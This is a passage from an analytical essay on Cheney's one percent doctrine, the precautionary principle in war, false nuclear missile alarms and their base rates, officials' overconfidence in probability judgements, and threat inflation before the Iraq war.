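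Friedman makes the same point about insurance. Someone with a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 problem should pay no more than $100 to prevent it, but someone who thought the problem was certain would pay up to $10,000. He thinks treating unlikely threats as certain made the Iraq war and a $600 billion defence budget seem sensible.

Most people would exceed his $100 limit, because they will pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. Stern and Wiener allow for this with a "catastrophe premium". They suggest people might mind a 1 percent chance of losing 500,000 lives at once more than 5,000 separate deaths, or perhaps even more than 50,000. The larger figure implies a tenfold premium, which would raise the benefit of the strike in the example from 8 to 80. Only a hundredfold premium would raise it to 800, and the same premium would have to apply to any catastrophe the strike might cause.

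A defender could reply that many responses are all or nothing. A government can't send 1 percent of a commando team, and once it has decided to send one, it should plan the raid as thoroughly as if it were sure of the threat. This is sensible advice for carrying out a raid, but it doesn't help the government decide whether to order one, because the government would take on the raid's full expense and risks with only a 1 percent chance of needing it.

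Paulos imagines a doctor who thinks that a patient with a sore throat and fatigue has at least a 1 percent chance of cancer, and orders chemotherapy because tests would take too long. This is a fair criticism of the doctrine taken literally, because a 1 percent suspicion usually calls for a test. Paulos also compares Cheney to a gambler who bets his house on rolling a 12 because the chance is almost 3 percent. That comparison is less fair, because Cheney wanted to avoid a disaster rather than win a prize.

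### Acting without analysis

Suskind puts most weight on what Cheney said about analysis. He told The American Prospect that the doctrine "separates analysis from action" and makes "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power. A Washington Monthly post went further, arguing that almost anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, so a government with that threshold can act whenever it likes. Because the Bush administration did not act on every 1 percent threat, the post concluded that the doctrine was a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis.

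Waldron, with some irony, calls the method "liberating" because officials no longer have to find out whether something has happened before they respond. He applies it to torture. Many opponents of torture make an exception for a prisoner known to have hidden a nuclear bomb that is about to go off. Under Cheney's rule, the exception would cover any prisoner with a 1 percent chance of knowing about a bomb that might not exist. Waldron also describes American officials' suspicion that al-Qaeda was hiding map coordinates in the pixels of digital photographs. Soldiers flooded Grand Central Station in New York several times in 2003 as a result, but by his account the suspicion was unfounded.

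Even a 1 percent rule needs analysis. Analysts have to judge whether the probability of a threat is 1 percent or only 0.1 percent, and experience is a poor guide to such small numbers. If fifty similar cases each carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, there would be about a 60 percent chance that none occurred. At a 0.1 percent risk, that chance would be about 95 percent. Analysts would need hundreds of cases to tell the two risks apart. They also have to work out which response would help. In November 2001 it mattered whether Mahmood had offered al-Qaeda materials, designs or only conversation, because each would have called for different arrests and precautions.

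Cheney was speaking two months after a surprise attack, and may only have meant that officials should not use doubt as an excuse for delay. Washington Monthly found that attitude understandable in the first months, when American intelligence agencies had very little information and there were credible reports that al-Qaeda might be close to making anthrax weapons. It criticized Bush and Cheney for not having adjusted their approach a year later, when they knew much more.

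In The American Presidency Project's *Interview of the Vice President by Jonathan Karl, ABC News* (2008), Cheney called the administration's policies on surveillance, interrogation and detention "crucial", and said that nobody on the morning after 11 September would have bet on going so long, by then seven years, without another attack. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and the government does nothing, there is a 93 percent chance that seven years will pass without one. Cheney was talking about attacks of every size, which people in 2001 thought much more likely than 1 percent a year. The quiet years are therefore some evidence that his policies worked against attacks in general, but very weak evidence that they worked against the rare nuclear attack that prompted his rule.

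### A hundred threats, and the risks of responding

Suppose an intelligence agency has a hundred unconnected reports of planned attacks, each with a 1 percent chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, so a supporter of the doctrine can argue that ignoring them all will probably end in disaster. But on average only one is true, so a critic can reply that a government that acts on them all will act needlessly about 99 times.

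Which of them is right depends on the cost of the response. Ignoring all hundred reports has an expected cost of 1,000, from the one real attack. If each response costs 5 and averts 80 percent of a real attack, acting on every report costs 500, plus the 200 in harm that the response to the real attack does not avert, for a total of 700. If each response costs 20, the total rises to 2,200. A government may therefore do well to watch a hundred laboratories to catch one bomb-maker, but it could not sensibly go to war over every report.

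The 63 percent figure assumes that the reports are independent. If they all came from one informant and depended on his honesty, there would be a 1 percent chance that all hundred were true and a 99 percent chance that none were. The expected number of real threats would still be one, but the case for acting on every report would seem much less urgent.

Treating every threat as certain also makes it impossible to rank them. Suppose a government can respond to only one of two threats, each of which would cause a loss of 800 if real. One has a 40 percent chance of being real and the other has a 1 percent chance. Responding to the first averts an expected loss of 320, and responding to the second averts 8. An official who treats both as certain has no reason to prefer either. Waldron says that American homeland security had no way to order its priorities and so had to "race off in every direction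 at once".

The doctrine becomes contradictory if the response could also cause a catastrophe. In 2001, for example, the United States could have considered sending troops into Pakistan to seize the scientists. Pakistan already had nuclear weapons, and an invasion might have had a 1 percent chance of bringing down its government and letting extremists take a weapon. Under Cheney's rule, Bush would have had to treat that outcome as certain too, so the rule would have both required and forbidden the invasion.

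Friedman takes the general form of this objection from Sunstein, who argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent because doing nothing is also risky. If the principle forbids every choice that might end badly, it forbids every option, including doing nothing. In the book Waldron reviews, Sunstein calls the hazards that a precaution creates or increases "substitute risks".

Suppose that each needless strike has a 1 percent chance of provoking an attack as bad as the one feared. A government that strikes on all hundred reports then has about a 63 percent chance of provoking at least one such attack. Even if its strikes stopped every real attacker, it would still face about the same 63 percent chance of catastrophe as if it had never struck.

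A defender of the doctrine can reply that an enemy who wants a nuclear weapon will keep trying, whereas the danger from a short military operation may pass in weeks. A 1 percent chance each year adds up to 26 percent over thirty years, which is far worse than a single 1 percent risk. This is a good argument for the operation if it would end the enemy's efforts for that long. But the defender is now comparing the two risks and choosing the smaller, which can be done with any probabilities and doesn't require the 1 percent rule.

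### The precautionary principle applied to war

Stern and Wiener describe the 2002 strategy as the precautionary principle applied to war, and part of their evidence is that Bush's language closely resembled that of environmental officials. In 2002 Bush said that if Americans waited for threats to "fully materialize", they would have "waited too long". That year Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that people who smell smoke don't wait until the house is burning down to tackle the cause.

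The Bush administration and European Greens each opposed precautions that the other favored. Bush's head of regulation called the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn", and Bush cited gaps in the science when he opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, a leading Green, asked for "new and definite findings" before any military intervention. Stern and Wiener remark that European Greens objected when industry asked for such findings before regulation.

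Similar language does not prove that the reasoning is similar. Olivier Godard objected that the Iraq war did not fit the more sophisticated versions of the precautionary principle. The European Commission's version of February 2000, for example, calls for scientific risk analysis, a comparison of costs and benefits, and measures that are proportionate and provisional. Stern and Wiener reply in a footnote that the war and the strategy match the more aggressive versions, which lack these safeguards. It would be especially hard to make a war provisional, because a government cannot reverse an invasion as a regulator can lift a ban.

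The aggressive versions also make the accused party prove its innocence. During the 1990s, the United States and the UN Security Council had to find evidence of forbidden Iraqi weapons before they authorised further sanctions or intervention. By December 2002, the White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, said, "The burden of proof lies with Saddam Hussein." Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, made the same argument to the UN in February 2003, and his Democratic predecessor, Madeleine Albright, agreed. A good reason for shifting the burden is that a government knows more about its own weapons than any outsider does, and pressure may make it reveal what it knows.

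A government accused of hiding weapons may be unable to prove its innocence even if it tries. It has to account for every warehouse and cellar in the country, whereas a chemical manufacturer can show that a substance is safe by testing it in a laboratory. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, said his team had reported only that Iraq could not answer all the inspectors' questions, but that the Bush administration took "unaccounted for" to mean "existing".

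A 1 percent threshold makes it even harder to clear an accused state. In the earlier inspection example, the suspicion started at 30 percent and the inspectors were right 90 percent of the time. A clean report lowers the suspicion to about 4.5 percent, well below the example's 12.5 percent strike threshold. The government would hold back under that threshold but strike under a 1 percent rule. To clear the accused state with a single report, the inspectors would have to be right nearly 98 percent of the time.

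Friedman argues that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, though not proof of it. Supporters of precaution often deny this, but if finding a weapon would make a hidden programme more probable, a competent search that finds nothing must make it less probable. The size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to find the weapons if they existed, so a government that dismisses a clean report should be able to explain what the inspectors could have missed.

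### Weighing the whole set of risks

Stern and Wiener propose that the government do a "full portfolio analysis" before it acts, and that a White House office review it. The analysis weighs the reduction in the feared risk and any side benefits, such as freeing people from a dictator, against the cost of acting and the new risks that action creates, such as more recruits for al-Qaeda. They point out that a government should not decide only on whether the threat is real, because removing a real threat may do more harm than living with it, and an uncertain threat may be worth removing if the remedy is cheap and safe.

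Studies of the Iraq war disagree widely about its costs. In 2002 the economist William Nordhaus put the cost over a decade at $99 billion if the war was short and went well, and at $1.9 trillion if it dragged on. A 2003 study by Davis and colleagues compared war with continued containment of Saddam Hussein and strongly favoured war. It forecast $125 billion in spending and 35,000 deaths over thirty years. Wallsten and Kosec estimated that by 2005 the war had already cost $268 billion in direct expenses and killed about 32,000 people. Neither of the last two studies counted the chance that the war would increase terrorism.

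The same figures allow a rough test of the case for a low threshold. Suppose Iraq had been the source of the entire 1 percent annual risk of 500,000 deaths, and the war removed it completely. At $6.5 million a life, the benefit would be about $32.5 billion a year. In Wallsten and Kosec's estimates, which put a money value on deaths and injuries, the war's costs up to 2005 exceed the costs it avoided by about $312 billion. The benefit would take nearly ten years to cover the first two or three years of the war. Someone who expected the danger to last for decades might accept that, but Iraq turned out not to have the weapons.

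Portfolio analysis is open to abuse because a government can add benefits to the analysis after the event. When the search for weapons failed, the Bush and Blair governments made liberation and democracy their main stated reasons for the war, though they had emphasized these much less beforehand. Waldron worries instead that Sunstein's similar approach gives too little attention to who is harmed. Iraqi civilians suffered much of the harm from a precaution meant to protect Americans.

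Most of the entries in such an analysis are also uncertain. Friedman still thinks it is useful, because it brings the downsides of a precaution into the debate and makes officials admit that they are choosing between risks. In his view, hawks are no more cautious than doves, because they worry more about enemies but less about the dangers their own defences create.

Supporters of the Iraq war replied that the risks of waiting were growing. Kenneth Pollack, who had written a book favouring invasion, said the choice was between a war now, at significant cost, and a later war whose costs "may be unimaginable". Rice defended the decision in similar terms when Tenet's memoir appeared, and Fox News quoted her as saying that imminence depends on whether "you're in a stronger position today to deal with the threat" than you will be tomorrow.

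Rice's test accounts for the danger that a target will become harder to hit, which the strict imminence rule ignores. But the test leaves out how likely the enemy is to attack, so a government could use it to justify attacking any neighbour whose army was growing. Stern and Wiener object that Pollack's argument would permit strikes on countries that cannot currently attack, based on conjecture about their plans. Pollack also leaves out the possibility that no war will come. If the chance of the later war is 1 percent, even a war now that is certain to succeed is worthwhile only if it does less than a hundredth as much harm as the later war would.

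## How far warnings and official estimates can be trusted

A government judging whether the chance of attack exceeds its strike threshold usually starts from a warning, such as a radar alarm, an agent's report or an analyst's judgement. Its estimate of that chance should then depend on both how reliable such warnings are and the base rate, or how often attacks happen. When attacks are very rare, most alarms are false, even if the equipment is excellent.

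### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Suppose an attack comes on one night in 1,000, and an alarm has a 99 percent chance of sounding during an attack and a 1 percent chance on a quiet night. In a million nights there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the alarm would sound for 990 of them. It would also sound on 9,990 of the 999,000 quiet nights. Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms would be real, so an officer who hears one should put the chance of attack at about 9 percent.

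If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and a warning system sounds an alarm in 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of the time when there is no attack, then the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 9 percent. The alarm is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, but those odds started at 1 to 999 and rise only to about 1 to 10. Many people would say the chance is 99 percent, because they confuse the chance of an alarm during an attack with the chance of an attack during an alarm.

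A second alarm from a different instrument multiplies the odds by 99 again, which raises the chance of attack to about 91 percent. If the second instrument is working but stays silent, the odds are divided by 99 and the chance returns to one in 1,000. Both results assume that the instruments fail for unrelated reasons. If two screens take their data from one computer, a fault in that computer sets off both, so the second alarm leaves the chance at 9 percent. Even if only one false alarm in ten came from a fault that affects both instruments, two alarms would put the chance of attack at 47 percent instead of 91.

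In the earlier example with a strike threshold of 8.2 percent, a single alarm would be just enough to justify a strike, and a government that acted on it would be wrong ten times in eleven. If the government had a minute to spare, it would do far better to check a second instrument first.

Engineers can also change how strong a signal must be before the alarm sounds. The table gives invented figures for one system at three settings, with the same base rate of one in 1,000.

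| Setting | Attacks detected | Quiet nights with an alarm | Missed attacks per million nights | False alarms per million nights | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Strict | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 47% |

Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one catches 99 more attacks but adds about 49,000 false alarms. That is nearly 500 false alarms for each additional attack caught, while the 8.2 percent threshold allows only about eleven. A government could not sensibly strike whenever the sensitive alarm sounded, but it could use that alarm to send crews to their aircraft.

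Nobody knows the true base rate of missile attacks, but no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so it must be far below one night in 1,000. If it were one in a million, a single alarm would raise the chance of an attack to about one in 10,000, and it would take three independent alarms to make an attack about as likely as not. In a severe crisis, though, an officer might put the chance at one in ten before any alarm, and a single alarm would then raise it to about 92 percent. The officer would be right to take the same alarm much more seriously in a crisis, but a faulty computer is no less likely to fail then.

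### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning screens of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missiles on behalf of the United States and Canada. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a report that accompanies *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

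NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was a test, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed something was wrong because they also received information directly from the sensors. The satellites that detect launches were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had not detected them. Officers declared the warning false in under six minutes.

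The simulated attack appeared at several command centres at once, but they were all displaying data from NORAD's computers, so their displays counted as only one alarm. The satellites and radars provided the independent check. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive history based on declassified documents, reports that NORAD had meanwhile launched ten fighters and that the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off without him.

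Brown told Carter that the system had corrected the error automatically, and that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Within seven months NORAD's computers had produced three more false alarms, from a different cause. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown traced them to a minicomputer that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command centres. When there were no missiles to report, the messages should have contained only zeros, but the minicomputer had begun inserting 2s at random.

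The alarm on 28 May lasted six seconds. On 3 June, SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, and within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's display also began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly landed. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, showed no attack, and neither did the sensors, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes. Engineers changed the software to catch the fault, but the change didn't work when the fault returned on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again.

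According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the numbers in June 1980 formed no recognisable pattern of attack, whereas the 1979 simulation had looked realistic. A signal that would be unusual in a real attack has a lower likelihood ratio, however alarming the number on the screen.

Sensors make mistakes too. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). The radar had mistaken an incoming space object for a missile (National Security Archive, *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*). Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes an earlier alarm, in June 1978, that lasted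 seven minutes and came from a system near the end of the warning sequence. Other sensors should have detected a real missile earlier, so an attack seemed very unlikely from the beginning.

Sources disagree about what caused the false alarm of November 1979 and how American forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion, because nobody could explain why test software had entered the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the failure "could not be replicated". The Arms Control Association reports that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces.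 Brown wrote this within two weeks of the event, though he had an interest in reassuring the president.

The date of the best-known story about the alarms is uncertain. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, and the Arms Control Association dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November, but his figure of 2,200 missiles is closer to the 2,020 that SAC's display showed in June.

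Officials and historians also disagree about how dangerous the alarms were. Brown assured Carter that the safeguards were enough to prevent any offensive action based on false information. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, rejects the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. But the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if the alarms had come while relations with Moscow were tense or the Soviet Union was testing missiles.

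Brown was right that people caught every error, but there were only six alarms, and none came during a severe crisis. If officers mishandled one alarm in ten, they would still have had a slightly better than even chance of handling all six correctly. Fixing the equipment was also slow. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed poor management and inadequate computers. One of the faults was in a 46-cent chip, but the agency's 1985 testimony put the eventual cost of repairs at over $16 million.

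In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo of June 1980, Odom wanted to make the president's decision less urgent. He compared American nuclear war plans to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He urged investment in forces and communications that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". A president with such forces would lose less by waiting, and could hold off responding to an alarm until the evidence was much better.

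### Soviet and Russian warnings

On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later said that the system gave the alert its highest level of confidence. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a siren and a large red screen flashing the word "launch". Petrov had "a funny feeling in my gut", put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50 and reported a malfunction.

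He also said later that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Since five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, a warning of five was weak evidence of a first strike, even if the satellites were usually reliable.

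Most of what historians know about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own later interviews. He commanded no missiles, and his superiors could also have waited for the radars, so it is hard to say how close the Soviet Union came to firing. His report concealed his uncertainty. If he had passed on his actual estimate of 50 percent, it would have exceeded almost any threshold a frightened government might have chosen.

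Russia had another false warning on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought its path looked like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase that he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. The operators kept tracking the rocket and saw that it was not heading for Russia.

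Some writers consider this the closest Russia has come to launching its missiles. Others think Russian officials exaggerated the episode, and point out that relations with the United States were fairly good and that a single rocket was an unlikely way to start a war. Nobody knows what Yeltsin would have done if the rocket had been heading for Moscow.

The Soviet Union had also tried to predict an attack before anyone launched a missile. In 1981 its intelligence services began a programme called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad looked for signs that Western governments were preparing for war, such as lights on late in ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. The KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model to judge whether the United States had become strong enough to be tempted to strike first.

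According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, the KGB's model contained about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. The model set American power at 100 and measured Soviet power against that. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

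The score measured relative power, which is at best indirect evidence of an intention to attack. In the late 1940s the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union. The model's designers had no past American first strikes to test their weights against, so they couldn't know how probable an attack was at a score of 45, or whether the risk rose at all as the score fell. Because the score was a precise number, people using it could easily have overlooked this.

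The reports from abroad had a different weakness. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, said that his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Many such reports would have looked like strong confirmation, even though they all resulted from the same instructions. Office lights left on late are also poor evidence, because cleaners and officials finishing budgets work late too.

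### The attacks that governments missed

The Soviet leaders who started VRYAN had good reason to fear missing an attack, because they had lived through June 1941, when Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade. Brown had the same fear in June 1980, when he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Israel had raised its readiness at considerable expense in the spring of 1973 for an Egyptian attack that did not come, which made a full mobilisation harder to justify that October.

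At Pearl Harbor, American radar operators detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before they attacked. Copple recounts that the lieutenant on duty assumed they were American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them. This was a reasonable guess, since aircraft approaching Hawaii had almost always been friendly. His mistake was failing to radio the aircraft to check, which would have taken almost no effort.

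Other people in Hawaii had evidence that might have changed his mind. The Navy knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign that a country is about to abandon its embassies, but it did not tell Army intelligence. Both services had orders to share secrets with as few people as possible, which made it harder for anyone to see independent signs of an attack together.

In 2001, American intelligence agencies had many reports that al-Qaeda was planning a major attack. In a briefing on 6 August, the CIA told President Bush that bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. But the briefing gave no date or target, and most of that summer's reports pointed to attacks overseas. Even an official who believed an attack was very likely would have struggled to decide which airport, embassy or city to protect.

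Israel had a much more specific warning of the Hamas attack of October 2023. According to Copple, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan called Jericho Wall, but 14 months before the attack officials dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They believed Hamas could not carry out such an operation and that Israel's likely response would deter it. A commission that investigated the 1973 surprise attack had recommended reforms to encourage dissent among analysts, but the same sort of error happened again fifty years later.

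Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that an attack happened can usually find earlier signs of it. Judging how strong that evidence was also requires counting how often the same signs appeared when no attack followed. The Egyptian troops near the Suez Canal in 1973 were weak evidence of war because Egypt held exercises every year. The field hospitals that Russia set up near Ukraine's border days before the 2022 invasion were much better evidence, because an army on exercise has less need of them.

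These failures are a better argument for modest precautions than for early first strikes. In 2001 no one knew whom to strike in time to stop the hijackings. By the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders expected an attack that day and considered a pre-emptive air strike, but they decided against it, partly because they feared losing American support. An attack was almost certain by then, so they were weighing the consequences of striking rather than the quality of the warning.

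### How well officials judge probabilities

Few warnings come with a known error rate, so officials usually have to judge the probabilities themselves. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College (not the Benjamin Friedman who criticised the one percent doctrine), tested how well they do this. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries at four military colleges in North America and Europe, collecting 63,130 judgements.

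Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Friedman found that statements they called 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

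Friedman scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to everything would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were more often true, so they had useful knowledge, but they lost the benefit by being too sure. If 57 percent of a group of statements are true, someone who calls each of them 90 percent likely will average 0.354, while someone who says 57 percent will average 0.245. He found that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

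Officials were especially prone to false positives, or believing statements that were untrue. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, a gap of 33 points, while statements they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time, a gap of 22 points. The wording of the questions could have caused this, so Friedman ran an experiment with 280 pairs of opposite questions. For example, he asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two questions should have added up to about 100 percent, but across all the pairs they added up to 110.

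Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. An official asked "Is this state planning to attack?" may therefore overestimate the probability even when nobody is deliberately exaggerating the threat. In the experiment, answers were too high by an average of about five percentage points per question. If the same error applied to a rare danger, an official who should have said 5 percent would say 10, which is above the 8.2 percent strike threshold.

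His other results cannot be applied as directly to threats of attack, because about half the statements in the paired questions were true, while most feared attacks never come. The same overcautious or overconfident habits would produce different figures where the base rate was much lower, so we can't conclude that an attack officials call 10 percent likely really has a 32 percent chance of happening. The difficulty of the questions also matters, since a survey full of surprising facts will make almost anybody look overconfident.

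The main limitation, which Friedman acknowledges, is that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so he was measuring their quick intuitions. He argues that these still matter because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders often decide under pressure. One of his examples is the Bush administration's intuitive assumption that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq. Officials were even more overconfident in a smaller set of forecasts than on trivia questions. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of percentages, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

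Friedman found that a short lesson made officials' estimates more accurate. He gave 689 randomly chosen officials about a page to read on the overconfidence of earlier groups, which took them two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not receive it (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from their being less certain. But even the trained group would have done better on average by answering 50 percent to every question. Friedman tested people only once, so he could not tell whether the effect would last until their next crisis.

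Studies of real intelligence forecasts have had more mixed results. Friedman reports that David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian Middle East analysts and found the forecasts underconfident. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments for senior officials. The early judgements were quite overconfident, but later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall.

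Friedman thinks these samples are too small and narrow to show how officials in general behave. Their advantage is that they are real forecasts, by analysts who had time to gather evidence. It is quite possible that a specialist's written forecast is too cautious and that the minister who reads it is too sure of what it means. A government could then have decent intelligence and still make overconfident decisions.

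Underconfidence can also do harm. If attacks that analysts call 60 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time, their government will sometimes wait when its own threshold calls for action. Telling every analyst to be less certain would make this worse. To learn which way its analysts err, an agency has to record their forecasts as probabilities and compare them with what happened. Even then, checking calibration on major surprise attacks would take a very long time, because there are so few.

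Friedman also recommends that analysts weigh several explanations instead of estimating the chance of only one. Before the Iraq war, American analysts concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq was importing were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, when they were for conventional rockets. If the analysts had been required to divide 100 percent among centrifuges, rockets and other uses, they could not have raised the chance of centrifuges without lowering the chance of another use. This would have made them consider how well the rocket explanation fitted the evidence, though they might still have reached the wrong answer.

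Few agencies keep records that would show how accurate their estimates are. American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting this data systematically, partly because they feared it would expose analysts to excessive criticism. Friedman gave the officials in his study individual feedback on their answers, and every group told him this was new to them.

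## Threat inflation and the case for war in Iraq

The officials Jeffrey Friedman studied were too sure of their answers even though nobody had given them a reason to exaggerate. Governments, armed services and exile groups often do have a reason to exaggerate foreign dangers, and most people learn about those dangers from them.

### What counts as threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), Thrall and Cramer define it as elites' attempt to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. It is not limited to one party or to supporters of war. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) describes a long bipartisan tradition of persuading Americans through fear and uses China and climate change as her examples.

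A speaker can inflate a threat without lying. Benjamin Friedman, the critic of the one percent doctrine, gives an example in a chapter published by the Cato Institute. Someone warns a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of people buried by snow in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may be true, but the speaker has left out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

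A false alarm does not prove that anyone inflated the threat. If the evidence supports a 30 percent chance of attack and an analyst reports 30 percent, the analyst has made no mistake, even though no attack will follow in seven of ten such cases. Other analysts misread the evidence in good faith. To distinguish either case from inflation, an investigator has to look at what the speaker knew at the time.

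Prudent planning for the worst case is also different from threat inflation. A navy can work out how it would fight after losing an aircraft carrier without predicting the loss. An official who presents such a scenario to the public as a forecast is inflating the threat.

The hardest case is a correct warning that looks false because deterrence worked. If a government learns of a planned invasion and moves its army to the border, and the enemy then calls the invasion off, the warning will look like a false alarm to anyone who never sees the enemy's plans. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, argues that President Kennedy's alarm over Soviet missiles in Cuba was misplaced, because the Soviet arsenal later grew from 3,322 warheads to about 45,000 and the United States survived. That is fair evidence that Americans could have lived with the missiles, but not proof, since the crisis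 itself may have made later Soviet leaders more careful.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four signs of threat inflation that an outsider can look for. Officials make claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible. They assume the worst on several largely unrelated questions. They accept weak evidence for the threat but demand strong evidence against it. The fourth sign is circular reasoning, as when the Bush administration treated Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

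The pattern of worst-case claims is especially useful because honest errors should be too low as often as too high, so four unrelated errors would all be too high only one time in sixteen. But honest errors can be related. An analyst who wrongly assumes that a dictator is hiding something will misread the evidence on the dictator's laboratories, imports and speeches in the same direction, without any wish to mislead.

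### Why people exaggerate threats

Thrall and Cramer sort explanations of threat inflation into four groups. Realists argue that leaders focus on the worst case, above all after a surprise attack, because they cannot be certain what other governments are doing and a mistake could be fatal. On this view, much of what critics call inflation is a disagreement about probabilities that looks settled only in hindsight, and better intelligence can reduce it but not eliminate it.

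Psychological explanations concern how people process information. People who expect a threat interpret ambiguous facts as evidence of one. Hussein had sought nuclear weapons before, so American officials could easily read his lack of cooperation as a sign that he was doing so again. People also tend to attribute a rival's arms purchases to his aggressive character and their own to their circumstances. Some biases protect a person's self-esteem or an earlier decision, so a leader can serve his own interests while sincerely believing that he is serving the country's.

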